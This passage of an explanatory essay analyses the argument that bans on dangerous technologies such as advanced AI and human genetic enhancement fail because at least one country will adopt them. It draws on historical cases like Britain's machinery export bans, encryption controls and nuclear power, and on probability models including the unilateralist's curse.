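# The "Only One Country Needs to Adopt It" Argument Against Banning Dangerous Technologies

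## What does the argument say, and where does it come from?

Governments sometimes ban a technology, or hold back from developing it, because they expect it to do great harm. A common objection, called here the one-country argument, is that such restraint cannot work. Countries differ in ideology, law and interest, so at least one of them will adopt the technology whatever the others decide. The technology will then spread from there, or give that country so large an advantage that its rivals have to adopt it too. On this view, a ban only determines who gets the technology first.

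People have made the argument mostly about advanced artificial intelligence and human genetic enhancement, which means altering or selecting embryos to produce healthier, smarter or stronger people. Heads of AI companies use it to explain why they don't stop on their own, and the AI start-up Mechanize based an essay on a similar claim. Most versions are only a sentence or two long, so it is easy to miss how many separate claims they contain.

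### The four premises

Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Some country will be willing to adopt the technology.
2. That country will be able to adopt it.
3. Its adoption will spread to the other countries or harm them.
4. The other countries cannot prevent this.

The conclusion is that restraint by the other countries fails.

People who make this argument usually expect some country to be willing because countries differ. In *The designer baby debate could start a war*, an extract from the book *Hacking Darwin*, Jamie Metzl expects states to take up genetic engineering at different rates because their histories, cultures and institutions differ. Metzl imagines a Central Asian country that becomes a hub for enhancing embryos, and whose leaders see the industry as a moral duty as well as a source of money and strategic strength. Such a government would disagree with its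 neighbours about whether the technology is bad, and would not think of itself as reckless. The argument depends on at least one government taking such a view or having another motive to go ahead.

A country may want a technology without being able to make it. *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (Joy, 2000), the text of a short talk by Sun Microsystems co-founder Bill Joy, compares the weapons of the twentieth century with the technologies he expected in the twenty-first. Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons often required large-scale work such as uranium processing, or knowledge and facilities that few people had. Joy thought the new technologies would more likely be small, portable and within reach of small groups. How far the ability premise holds therefore depends on the kind of technology. The same country must also be both willing and able. If the governments most eager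 for a technology cannot build it, and the few that could build it do not want it, the argument fails even though some country is willing and some country is able.

If one country goes ahead, the others have reason to worry only if the effects cross its borders, which might happen in several ways. One is diffusion, the spread of a technology from where people first made or used it to other places, by trade, publication, theft or travel. People can spread genetic enhancement themselves. Metzl points out that parents can go abroad for an altered embryo, and compares the inheritance of altered genes to modified crops turning up in the next field. Another is competitive pressure, the disadvantage a country faces when a rival has a useful technology and it does not. The rival's stronger army or economy is enough to create this pressure, even if the technology itself stays at home. A technology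 can also do damage at a distance.

How much one adopter matters depends on the size of these effects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) contrasts ozone-destroying chemicals, for which rules that some people evade may be enough, with tiny machines that copy themselves in the natural environment, for which "even a single breach could be terminal". It also depends on the purpose of the ban. A country that forbids enhancement because its citizens think it wrong may accept a competitive loss and still count the ban a success, which is one of the options Metzl lays out for its leader. But if the purpose is to keep altered genes out of the human species, the ban has failed as soon as a neighbouring country goes ahead.

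That leaves prevention, which covers stopping the adopter and shutting out the effects. Metzl is pessimistic about both. Keeping enhanced people out would require genetic tests at the border and pregnancy tests for visiting women, and would mostly fail because an altered genome looks like any other unless the original is available for comparison. The options for stopping the adopter range from persuasion to sanctions to invasion. Metzl treats military force as an option against a weak country but leaves open what anyone could do about China. Other methods depend on the technology, such as withholding a scarce material. Where one of them works, restraint can succeed even if the first three premises are true.

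The argument works only if all four premises are true. Someone who thinks each is 80 per cent likely, and treats them as independent, should put the chance that all four hold at only about 41 per cent. But they are probably not independent. A technology that is cheap and easy to hide is both easier for a willing country to build and harder for other countries to stop, so for that kind of technology the premises tend to be true or false together. A false premise removes this particular reason for thinking that restraint is hopeless, but it doesn't prove that a ban would work, because bans also fail for other reasons, such as evasion by a country's own citizens.

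### A weak version and a strong one

The argument can be read in two ways. The weak version is that one country cannot stop a technology by banning it under its own laws. The strong version is that no national or international restraint can stop it, even if every country except the one adopting it works together, using treaties, inspectors, export controls and sanctions.

The weak version is easy to believe, because a law passed in Washington does not bind a laboratory in Pyongyang. The strong version is about the limits of cooperation between states, so even many failed national bans would not establish it. People arguing about AI and genetics often move from the weak version to the strong one without saying so. They give the example of a single country that bans a technology while a rival keeps developing it, and conclude that nobody can stop it.

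The weak version bears most directly on unilateral restraint, in which one country or company holds back regardless of what the others do. Conditional restraint is holding back only if, or only for as long as, named others do the same. A country that restrains itself conditionally does not commit to falling behind, because its promise lapses when a rival breaks theirs. But it needs to find out in time that the rival has done so, which requires verification, the means by which parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. A holdout is a country that refuses to join an agreement, or joins and cheats. If a country refuses openly, the others at least know where to direct their pressure, whereas they have to discover cheating first.

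A letter from 1,224 employees of leading AI companies is a current example of people trying to make conditional restraint possible. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Fortune (2026) that the signatories do not want a pause now and that the companies want the option of one later. The letter does not commit anyone to holding back, but a conditional agreement would need the tools the employees requested.

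### From Vinge to Harari

People worried about technology outgrowing national politics before this argument appeared. In *Can we survive technology* (1955), the mathematician John von Neumann warned of a coming crisis because the effects of new machines and weapons now reached across an earth that was too small for them and too poorly organised politically. He also thought prohibition unrealistic, but his reason was that it ran against the whole outlook of industrial civilisation, an obstacle that would remain even if the world were a single country.

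The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge plainly stated the version that rests on rivals in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper he gave at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. He expected people to create greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. He called this event the Singularity, a point past which existing models of the future stop working. Vinge argued that if the Singularity can happen, it will, even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear" of it. Each advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage, he wrote, that laws or customs against such advances merely ensure "that someone else will get them first".

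This strong version of the argument is unusual because all the governments in Vinge's scenario agree about the danger. A country's willingness to go ahead must therefore come from competition, rather than from the clash of ideologies in Metzl's scenario. A government can fear the machine and still fear a rival owning it more. That motive is believable, but an agreement could weaken it, since a government that could see its rivals holding back would have less to fear from holding back itself. Vinge did not discuss this possibility. He turned next to whether people could confine a superhuman machine, and applied the same reasoning. He thought rules strict enough to make the machine safe would also make it less able, so human competition would favour the more dangerous models. If that is right, competition defeats safety standards as well as bans. Vinge did leave people some influence over how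 the change begins, which he compared to the small things that trigger an avalanche.

Seven years later, Joy argued the opposite view to a large audience in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (*Wired*, April 2000), warning that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) could make humans an endangered species. Dixon reported in *Manifest Technology* that Joy called for a public discussion of the risks and for the possible "voluntary relinquishment" of research in these areas. Joy was concerned with humanity as a whole, so a good reply had to establish the strong version.

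The inventor Ray Kurzweil shared Joy's fears, and by his own account had helped to cause them, but thought the remedy untenable. Kurzweil (2000) argued in *Promise + Peril* that nanotechnology grows out of a general trend towards smaller devices and that many separate projects pursue it for different ends, so there is no single programme to close. He wrote that giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations". He also argued that abandoning a broad field would drive it underground, where only terrorists and other irresponsible people would have the expertise.

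The objection about economic suicide applies only to a country that gives up a technology alone. If every country gave it up, all would lose its benefits, including the medical treatments that Kurzweil cared about, but none would fall behind a rival. The objection that a ban would drive work underground applies even to a worldwide ban, with a willing group in place of the willing country. Joy had made that objection easier to raise by stressing how small and portable the new technologies would be, because the features that made them frightening also made them hard to ban.

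Kurzweil accepted some restraint, but disagreed with Joy about how much to give up. He favoured what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. One example he gave was a guideline proposed by the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, that researchers should not build devices able to copy themselves in a natural environment.

Max More, a philosopher who promoted the technological enhancement of humans, took a harder line in Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He wrote that six billion people would never agree to forgo technologies that offered them large benefits and military power, and that the world had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons even though they were terrifying and fairly easy to detect. He argued that less cautious developers would refuse even Kurzweil's narrow limits. He put the chances of global relinquishment at "practically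 zero" and thought partial relinquishment worse than none, because it would disarm the responsible. He therefore concluded that open societies should speed up development. This conclusion goes well beyond the one-country argument, which at most establishes that holding back will not stop the technology. It also depends on separate premises about whether developing the technology first makes anyone safer.

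In an exchange of letters, *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, the MIT computer scientist Michael Dertouzos criticized Joy's position without appealing to competition from rivals. He rejected relinquishment because people are so bad at judging where a technology is heading that they cannot tell by reason alone which technologies to give up. Kurzweil kept to the objection about rivals, and used it again when an open letter called for a pause in research on AI more powerful than GPT-4. In *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models*, Kurzweil (2023) replied that those who agree to a pause may fall far behind the companies or nations that disagree.

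Bostrom had meanwhile limited the argument in ways that most of its users leave out. He granted that even if most countries passed and enforced laws against a destructive form of nanotechnology, those laws might bring no real safety if less scrupulous countries developed it anyway. He also doubted that the other countries could pay every irresponsible one to join a treaty, because strategic bargaining might prevent a deal even where everyone would gain from full membership. But his claim that a watertight ban would be exceedingly difficult assumed a world with many independent powers and fairly little surveillance, and technologies that need neither rare materials nor large manufacturing plants. If any of these conditions changes, the claim no longer follows. He proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that defences arrive first, and keeping force in reserve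 for extreme cases in which a country refused to accept controls.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari has probably brought the argument to more readers than anyone else, and he uses it to make the case for international control. Harari (2017), in *The age of disorder*, pointed out that a US ban on engineering human embryos would not stop North Korean scientists from doing it. If the work gave North Korea an important economic or military advantage, the United States would be tempted to break its own ban. In a hostile world, he wrote, "even a single country" that takes a high-risk, high-gain path forces the others to follow. He made the same argument to Worrall (2018), in *Will Smart Robots Fight Our Wars and Take Our Jobs?*, using China as the example. The Americans could ban genetic engineering, he said, but the ban would not last long if the Chinese were producing "super-humans". He said "we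 must have a global agreement" to prevent the worst outcomes.

Harari and Vinge both expect that someone will be willing and able to adopt a dangerous technology, and that competitive pressure will push others to follow. They disagree about whether this can be prevented. Vinge treats competitiveness as part of human nature, so he thinks laws only change who gets the technology first. Harari treats it as a political condition that people have changed before. His main evidence is the Cold War, when the fear of nuclear annihilation led rival powers to change how they dealt with each other. "Nothing is really inevitable," he said of the AI arms race in Axios' *How AI, surveillance and biometrics could converge in a tech arms race* (2020).

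The nuclear example counts against Vinge, since it shows governments limiting a deadly competition out of fear. It is weaker support for what Harari wants, because the powers avoided nuclear war while keeping their weapons, whereas a ban on enhancing humans would require countries to do without the technology. If one country is enough to break a national ban, as Harari assumes, then one holdout is also enough to break a treaty that all the others have signed, unless the members can persuade it, contain it or tolerate what it does. In 2017 Harari answered that humanity will probably need some kind of global identity and loyalty, but he did not explain how the members should deal with a country that feels no such loyalty.

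## What is the strongest case that no ban can hold?

Harari's answer to the one-country argument is a global agreement, but people who hold the strong version of the argument think an agreement would fail too. The fullest recent case for this view is *The future of AI is already written* (2025) by Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, three founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in its way by banning some technologies and promoting others, but the water still reaches the bottom. The founders expect much the same technologies to arrive in much the same order whatever anyone decides now. Like Vinge, they rely on competition rather than ideological conflict, so their argument would still apply if every government agreed about the ethics.

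### Inventions that arrive twice

Barnett and colleagues argue that an invention follows quickly once its ingredients exist, and that it hardly matters who makes it. They begin with inventions that two people made at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of smelting aluminium. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain each ran a jet engine in the spring of 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in February 1876. Barnett and colleagues see the same pattern in AI. They estimate that enough computing power for a model like GPT-4 first existed around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained GPT-4.

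The examples do show that stopping one inventor may achieve little. If France had banned aluminium smelting in 1885, Hall would presumably still have found the process. The telephone is a worse example, because Bell and Gray filed at the same patent office and a single national law could have stopped both. But nobody was trying to stop any of these people, and most of them worked cheaply. Simultaneous invention shows that anyone with the right training can have an idea, but not that somebody will pay for an illegal project that costs billions and needs a large staff. For such a project, the number of possible sponsors matters more than the number of people who have had the idea.

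Luke Drago, co-founder of the AI start-up Workshop Labs, answered the essay section by section in *Technocalvinism*, written for the Cosmos Institute, which funds and trains technologists. Drago points out that modern AI depended on several decisions that did not look profitable. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, with a billion dollars from donors who expected no return, and most of its staff did not expect ChatGPT to succeed. Drago concludes that such choices brought general AI decades closer. The figure is a guess, but the examples do suggest that the date depended on people's choices, and anyone who wants a ban to gain time cares mainly about the date.

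Barnett and colleagues also point to societies that developed separately. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been separate for more than ten thousand years, yet both had irrigated farms, street grids, the number zero, currency, tax officials and standing armies. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution. They compare this to the eyes of vertebrates and of octopuses and their relatives, which evolved separately but have almost the same camera-like structure.

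Drago's best counter-example is the wheel, which Barnett and colleagues list as something distant civilisations invented independently. People in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but never built carts, although the Maya had paved roads, one of them more than sixty miles long. The Incas used llamas to carry loads but never to pull them. Greek craftsmen built a mechanical computer for astronomy in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD.

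These cases refute the idea that every society invents the same things in a fixed order, but they are much weaker evidence against the one-country argument. The Aztecs could manage without carts as long as no rival had them, and their isolation ended in 1519. An isolated society's inventions are poor evidence, either way, about countries that trade with, spy on and threaten each other.

### Large advantages and no substitute

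Barnett and colleagues conclude that efforts to prevent a technology will fail when it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages" to those who adopt it. Governments may still manage to delay such a technology or regulate its use. They accept that the United States nearly gave up nuclear power and that the whole world has held back from cloning humans, and they explain both. People who give up nuclear power can heat their homes with coal or gas at about the same cost. Cloning would take decades or centuries to give a country any competitive advantage, so we can learn little from one generation of restraint. They think nuclear weapons are the proper test because they have no substitute.

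This claim is much narrower and more plausible than the one about the stream. It also applies differently to the two technologies that people most often use to make the one-country argument. AI that could do most human work would bring benefits quickly and have no close substitute. A genetically enhanced child would take about twenty years to reach the workforce. Harari makes the same argument about both technologies, but it is considerably weaker for genetics.

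Drago calls the position unfalsifiable because, whenever people restrain a technology, the position's defenders can decide afterwards that the technology never offered a decisive advantage. That is a fair criticism of how Barnett and colleagues handle cloning and nuclear power, since they explained both cases already knowing the outcomes. But the condition itself can be tested by judging each technology's advantages from what governments believed at the time, and only then looking at which bans held. Neither Barnett and colleagues nor Drago did this.

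Drago's most useful objection is that people can build a substitute where none exists. Solar and wind power could not compete with coal until governments and investors, worried about the climate, paid for years of development, so the lack of a substitute can be temporary. Drago wants the same effort to develop AI that helps workers instead of replacing them. This is a version of differential technological development, Bostrom's proposal in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones.

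It is less clear that the approach would work for AI. In an example from Barnett and colleagues, a person with a vacuum cleaner has to be in the room being cleaned, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. Drago replied in 2025 that tools for workers were already producing value while autonomous agents performed poorly, but that part of the reply is weaker now that agents have improved. Drago's other main example, the Apollo programme, shows that a government can bring a technology forward by decades, but not that anyone can delay one.

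### The technological completion conjecture

Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, from *The Future of Humanity* (2009), is a more careful version of the idea that technology eventually arrives. It holds that humanity will obtain all the "important basic capabilities" that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development efforts "effectively cease".

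Bostrom counts a technology as possible if physical laws and material constraints allow it. His conjecture concerns capabilities rather than particular machines, so humanity might reach a capability by an indirect route after neglecting or blocking the direct one. The conjecture sets no dates, and Bostrom adds that people who obtain a capability need not use it. A looser version circulates online. The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, for instance, omits the words "important basic" and so covers every technological capability that physics permits.

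Bostrom finds the idea plausible because general knowledge and instruments keep improving, until even a tiny effort is enough to develop something that everyone had neglected. This is a good reason to expect most bans to become harder to keep over time.

The conjecture is not evidence that bans fail, though. Bostrom names two ways it could be false. A capability might be too difficult to reach even with endless effort, or people might never develop the only technology that provides it, even though they could have and other research continues. A permanent, successful ban would be an example of the second. Anyone who cites the conjecture against bans is therefore already assuming that no ban will hold permanently. Even if the conjecture is true, a ban could last for three hundred years.

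### Britain's machines

These writers' main historical example is Britain's attempt to keep the Industrial Revolution at home. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) lists eleven statutes between 1695 and 1799. They covered textile machinery, the metal trades, and equipment for making paper, glass, pottery and leather goods, and the law also forbade skilled workers to emigrate. A notice in The Gazette, the government's official newspaper, warned that the export ban also covered machine parts, models and plans. Under rules printed in another Gazette notice, a captain who knowingly let banned tools on board forfeited £100, and a customs officer who let them through forfeited £100 and lost his job.

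People got around these laws for decades. ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer* describes John Holker, born near Manchester, who collected samples and tools for the French government and enticed English workmen to France. Macmillan's *A History of Western Society* gives William Cockerill, a Lancashire carpenter, as an example of the many ambitious workers who slipped out of Britain and took the new methods with them. *Industrial Policy and the Great Divergence* (Juhász and Steinwender, 2023) reports that after the Revolution, a French state bureau sometimes paid people who brought in British technology.

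Smugglers could buy insurance. Babbage's *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832) reported a rate of 30 to 40 per cent for taking prohibited machinery out of England, with a lower rate for larger quantities. At that price the ban worked like a tax. A machine worth £100 in Manchester would cost a foreign buyer up to £140 plus carriage, and a mill owner who expected to earn more than that from it would still buy. In a Commons debate of August 1843, reported in Hansard, a speaker estimated that foreigners paid 20 or 30 per cent more than British manufacturers for machines of the same quality.

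Seen this way, the case supports the condition in the Mechanize essay. A ban stops the people who would gain less from the technology than it costs them to evade the law. If the gain is very large, the cost of evasion must also be very large for the ban to work. Babbage noticed that prohibitions, though usually futile, can work for very large goods, because smugglers cannot easily hide them.

British policy was also inconsistent. Parliament allowed skilled workers to leave in the mid-1820s but kept the ban on exporting machines, and in 1825 a speaker in Hansard could not see why the two should be treated differently. In 1826 another speaker, in Hansard's *Exportation of Machinery*, complained that the country's best machine-makers were emigrating every day to build abroad what British firms could not export. Parliament lifted the ban in 1843.

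Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, conclude from Jeremy's history that Britain failed to meaningfully slow the international spread of its technology. That seems right for France. *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, a study of the Napoleonic Wars, found that mechanised cotton spinning expanded more in French regions that were better protected from British trade. French manufacturers were therefore mechanising while the ban was in force, and did so fastest where local conditions made it profitable. Pseudoerasmus (2016), in *The Napoleonic blockade & the infant industry argument*, doubts that the ban obstructed France much, and notes that French mills still looked backward in about 1866, more than twenty years after the ban ended.

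But this also means that the technology did not spread automatically to everyone who lacked it. Juhász and Steinwender stress that running the machines took a great deal of practical knowledge. *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein, 2025) found that in the late nineteenth century countries and colonies shifted towards the new industries only where people had access to written technical knowledge. In Japan this took a government programme, which included a large technical dictionary to give translators words for Western machinery. The technology spread only where recipients were willing to work at it, and in much of the world that took generations even without a ban.

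The British state was also weak by modern standards. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, an unsigned blog post about Jeremy's article, notes that smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports. It also notes that a spinning jenny was simple compared with chipmaking equipment, which has thousands of parts from several countries.

The British case has a more basic problem as an argument against banning dangerous technologies. Britain was using the machines as fast as it could while trying to keep them from everyone else, and its profits showed every rival how valuable they were. Its failure shows how hard it is for one country to keep a useful technology to itself, but it provides almost no evidence about whether several leading countries could agree to go without one.

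### Encryption, and Columbus's patrons

Barnett and colleagues' second case is from the 1990s, when the US government classed strong encryption as a munition and promoted the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that gave the authorities a way to read its users' messages. They say the effort collapsed within five years as encryption software spread over the internet. Their account simplifies the history slightly. They write that the government prosecuted developers, but in the best-known case prosecutors investigated Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, and closed the case in 1996 without charging him. The government also kept many of its export rules until 2000. Still, the controls did fail to keep strong encryption from the rest of the world. Anyone could copy the software for free, so there was no scarce material to withhold and no large object to stop at a port. Here too,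 one country was acting alone to restrict something its own companies wanted to sell.

Their remaining example is printing. Catholic monarchies used licensing and censorship against it but, they write, failed to stop the growth of Protestantism. But those rulers wanted to control what printers published, not abolish the press, and Spain and Italy did stay Catholic. All of these examples also come from people looking for bans that failed, so they can show that bans sometimes fail and help explain why, but they can't show how often.

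A different historical thesis comes closer to the one-country argument. In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), the geographer Jared Diamond argued that Europe's political division helped it overtake China. Christopher Columbus asked the king of Portugal for ships and failed, then tried two Spanish nobles, then the king and queen of Spain, who refused at first and later agreed. He needed only one backer, so the earlier refusals did not stop him. China had sent out much larger fleets from 1405, but after a struggle between factions at court, the government ended the voyages in the 1430s and let the shipyards decay. Because one government ruled the whole coast, a captain who wanted to continue had no other ruler to ask.

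Diamond's comparison makes the willingness premise more believable, since several independent sponsors are more likely to include a willing one. But the rulers who refused Columbus only declined to fund his voyage; they had not banned ocean voyages. The expedition that finally sailed was also modest, with three small ships. If only two or three governments can afford a project, its inventor has far fewer patrons to try.

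The Chinese half of the story counts against Barnett and colleagues' argument. A state gave up a technology in which it led the world, and the decision held throughout its territory because it controlled every possible sponsor. Politics decided the outcome, which is hard to reconcile with their image of a stream that reaches the valley floor whatever people do. However, the decision did not bind anyone outside China, and Portuguese ships arrived within a century. To achieve the same result worldwide, an agreement would have to cover every government able to pay for the technology.

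### Controlling AI as the costs fall

Erdil and Besiroglu, two of the three Mechanize authors, were more cautious when they looked at AI regulation before founding the company. They gave several reasons to think that controls could work. Training advanced AI takes enormous amounts of compute, whose physical footprint is hard to hide, so it falls under Babbage's exception. They thought governments could enforce limits on training runs above roughly 10²⁷ calculations "for some time", and that a frightening and visible failure of an AI system might persuade governments to act.

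Erdil and Besiroglu list the military value of AI, the size of the economic gains, and falling costs as reasons a ban might not hold. They cite two estimates from computer vision, in which better software halves the compute needed for a given result every 16 months or every 9 months. After ten years, a system that takes 10²⁷ calculations today would take about 5 × 10²⁴ at the slower rate and about 10²³ at the faster one. They also cite an estimate that the price of hardware halves about every two and a half years, which would make each calculation 16 times cheaper over the same decade. A government would have to keep lowering its limit on computation and monitor more and smaller computers. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that the human brain learns with very little energy and data, so AI's requirements may be able to fall much further.

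This is the strongest part of the case because it explains why a ban that works at first might later fail. But it assumes that software would keep improving at its old pace under the ban. Much of that improvement comes from researchers at large AI companies running experiments that use a lot of compute. A ban that restricted those experiments would probably also slow the fall in costs, though people elsewhere could still work on cheaper methods.

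Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that controls on AI will probably be more like nuclear arms control, which is imperfect and has not stopped proliferation, than like the regulation of nuclear power. They judge it "unlikely" that regulation will block explosive growth, which they define as world output rising more than 30 per cent above its previous peak in a single year. This is a much weaker claim than that no ban can hold, because controls could delay such growth by years, or keep a particular dangerous kind of system out of use, even if they eventually failed to prevent it. The comparison with nuclear weapons is also less discouraging than it sounds, since most countries have never built any.

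In 2023 Erdil and Besiroglu also called the record of regulating technologies that could raise output tenfold "sparse", because there have been few if any such technologies. Two years later, with Barnett, they wrote that history is "replete" with examples like nuclear weapons. They had added printing and encryption as examples, but neither raised output tenfold in anything like the way they expect AI to.

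By then they were selling automation, and the essay ends with an invitation to apply for engineering jobs. Drago thinks talk of inevitability is a recruiting pitch in a field where talent is scarce, and argues that people who believed it would have no need to persuade anyone. That doesn't follow, because someone can be sure that automation is coming and still want it sooner, or want to be the one who profits. But Mechanize does gain if engineers and governments believe that restraint is futile, which is a reason to trust its founders' examples more than their confidence. Drago also has a commercial interest, because Workshop Labs is building one of the alternatives that the reply recommends.

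## Will at least one country always be willing?

A person can reject the idea that technology is unstoppable and still accept the one-country argument's first premise, that some country will be willing. Even if each of the world's nearly 200 countries would probably refuse, it seems unlikely that all of them would.

### The arithmetic

If n countries decide independently whether to adopt a technology, and each has the same probability p of adopting it, the chance that they all refrain is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one adopts it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

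There are 195 countries, counting the members of the United Nations and its two observer states. If each has a 5 per cent chance of adopting the technology, the chance that at least one does is 99.995 per cent. If each has only a 1 per cent chance, it is still 86 per cent. The one-country argument is most persuasive in this form because it doesn't require anyone to predict which country will adopt.

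However, only countries able to adopt the technology count. If there are five, each with the same 5 per cent chance of adopting it, the chance that at least one will is 23 per cent. The smaller number applies to technologies that few countries can build, such as the most advanced AI.

The formula also assumes that governments decide separately, but they read the same research and watch each other. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that a shared norm against the technology takes hold and cuts each country's probability of adopting it to 0.1 per cent, and a 20 per cent chance that the norm fails and leaves each country at 24.6 per cent. Each country's overall chance of adopting is still 5 per cent, but the chance that at least one of the 195 adopts falls from near certainty to 34 per cent. Among five countries, it falls from 23 to 16 per cent. The figures are invented, but they show that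 knowing the average country's reluctance is of little use unless we also know whether countries tend to refuse together.

A defender of the premise can reply that a ban has to last. If five independent countries have a 23 per cent chance of producing an adopter in one decade, they have about a 72 per cent chance over five decades. This is a good reply, but it assumes that the decades are independent too. In the example with the norm, if the norm either takes hold for good or never does, the chance of an adopter rises only from 16 to 22 per cent over fifty years. If the norm can take hold or fail anew each decade, the chance rises to 57 per cent. How long norms last therefore matters about as much as how many countries there are.

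### The most optimistic government decides

Metzl expects some country to be willing because values differ, and Vinge because rivals compete. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, add honest error as a third reason. They imagine that any of the twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the earth by releasing sulphate particles into the air. All twenty want what is best for the world. Nineteen conclude that the risks are too great, but the most optimistic government judges that the benefits are larger and goes ahead, which lowers the temperature for everyone.

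They call the resulting bias towards action the unilateralist's curse. It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated the item's worth. In their model, each agent wants to go ahead only if a project's true value, V, is positive, but sees only V plus a random error. If V is negative, the chance p that an agent wrongly thinks it positive is 1 − F(−V), where F(x) is the probability that the error is no larger than x. The chance that at least one of N agents makes this mistake is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, the same formula as before.

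Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value is −1. Each agent then has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly favouring the project. With four agents, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50 per cent, and with twenty it is 97 per cent. Nobody in the model is selfish or biased, and most of the agents judge correctly.

The errors in the model are independent, which is less realistic for governments that rely on the same scientific reports. Shared evidence makes a single reckless outlier less likely, but if that evidence is misleading, many governments will make the same mistake.

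Bostrom and colleagues propose that people acting for the common good should make themselves less likely to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. They can start by sharing their data and reasoning, though people often still disagree afterward, and sometimes the data are dangerous to share. An agent who can't consult the others can ask what the project is likely to be worth if everyone else has judged it a bad idea. In one version of the model, where the true values of projects average zero and vary as much as the errors in agents' estimates, two such agents should each act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and four only if it is above 1. Agents can also keep their own opinions but defer to, for example, a law or a majority vote when deciding whether to act. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to stop recombinant DNA research until they could discuss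 its safety. The moratorium held until their conference at Asilomar the following February.

These remedies are harder to apply between countries. The paper acknowledges that where no international law exists, deferring to national laws would "merely create a new unilateralist situation between nations". In another of its examples, four of five nations agree to settle a geoengineering project by majority vote, while the fifth wants a vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result. The paper discusses whether the four should let the fifth vote, but not how they could stop the fifth from going ahead. The proposed principle is for governments that want the common good and accept that they may be wrong, so a government seeking an advantage over its rivals has no reason to follow it.

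People can also abandon good intentions when circumstances change. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could produce a chain reaction and an enormously powerful explosion. He decided to tell nobody, but changed his mind when war broke out and Germany seemed likely to be working on a bomb. According to the paper, his decision to confide in colleagues started Britain's atomic bomb project.

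### Why do so many countries refuse the same things?

If the simple formula described the world, regulation in one country would rarely stop a technology elsewhere. The economist Robin Hanson found that it often seems to, and discussed why in *The World Forager Elite*, a post on Overcoming Bias written during the COVID-19 pandemic. He had been reading the argument that a change in American attitudes killed nuclear power, and asked why, with dozens of competing nations, America's refusal didn't make the others more eager.

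Hanson grants that nuclear power is a special case. It is close to weapons technology, so the major powers may have put pressure on other countries. Few countries could build reactors on their own terms, either. But he sees the same convergence in the rules for aircraft, radio spectrum and prediction markets. Many people expected China to defy the consensus against human cloning, but it did not. Early in 2020, health authorities around the world dropped their usual approach to epidemics and adopted lockdowns and masks at almost the same time.

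Hanson argues that influential people around the world talk to each other and form a consensus, which regulators follow because they will be blamed more for a failure if they have deviated from it. Hanson compares this to a band of foragers who gossip about a problem until they agree, after which anyone who acts differently loses status. Hanson later added another mechanism to the post, crediting John Nye. Only a few nations can use a new technology at first, so they set the early rules, which regulators elsewhere then hesitate to defy. If that is right, restraint by the first countries able to use a technology could make later ones less likely to adopt it.

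Regulators might also have converged because they all found the best policy, as one reader suggested in reply to Hanson. Hanson thinks many of the shared policies are plainly bad, and points out that regulators changed course together even without strong new evidence. Hanson wants countries to experiment far more than they do.

### Nuclear power

The retreat from nuclear power was international. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024), a preliminary study, compared the growth in reactor numbers in 34 countries before and after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. Growth dropped at once and stayed low. In democracies, which had 294 of the world's 363 reactors in 1985, it fell by an average of 0.7 to 1.2 reactors per country per year, depending on the statistical controls. In the other countries it fell by about 0.3, and the simplest comparison showed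 no fall.

Makarin and colleagues attribute much of this to the fossil fuel industry. After Chernobyl, donations from fossil fuel companies became associated with votes against nuclear power in the US Congress, and British members of parliament sponsored by mining unions became much more likely to speak against it. These are correlations from two countries, so they don't show why the other democracies stopped building. But they suggest an alternative to Hanson's elite consensus, which is that countries with similar politics may have reacted in similar ways to the same accident.

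Governments made very different choices about nuclear power, even among neighbours. Jeffrey Heninger's case study for AI Impacts, *Resisted Technological Temptation: Nuclear Power* (2023), reports that France gets 70 per cent of its electricity from reactors. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany decided to close all of its reactors. Italy shut its four plants by 1990 after a referendum, and in 2011, 94 per cent of voters rejected a plan to build new ones. The United States kept its reactors but tightened safety rules so much that reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s.

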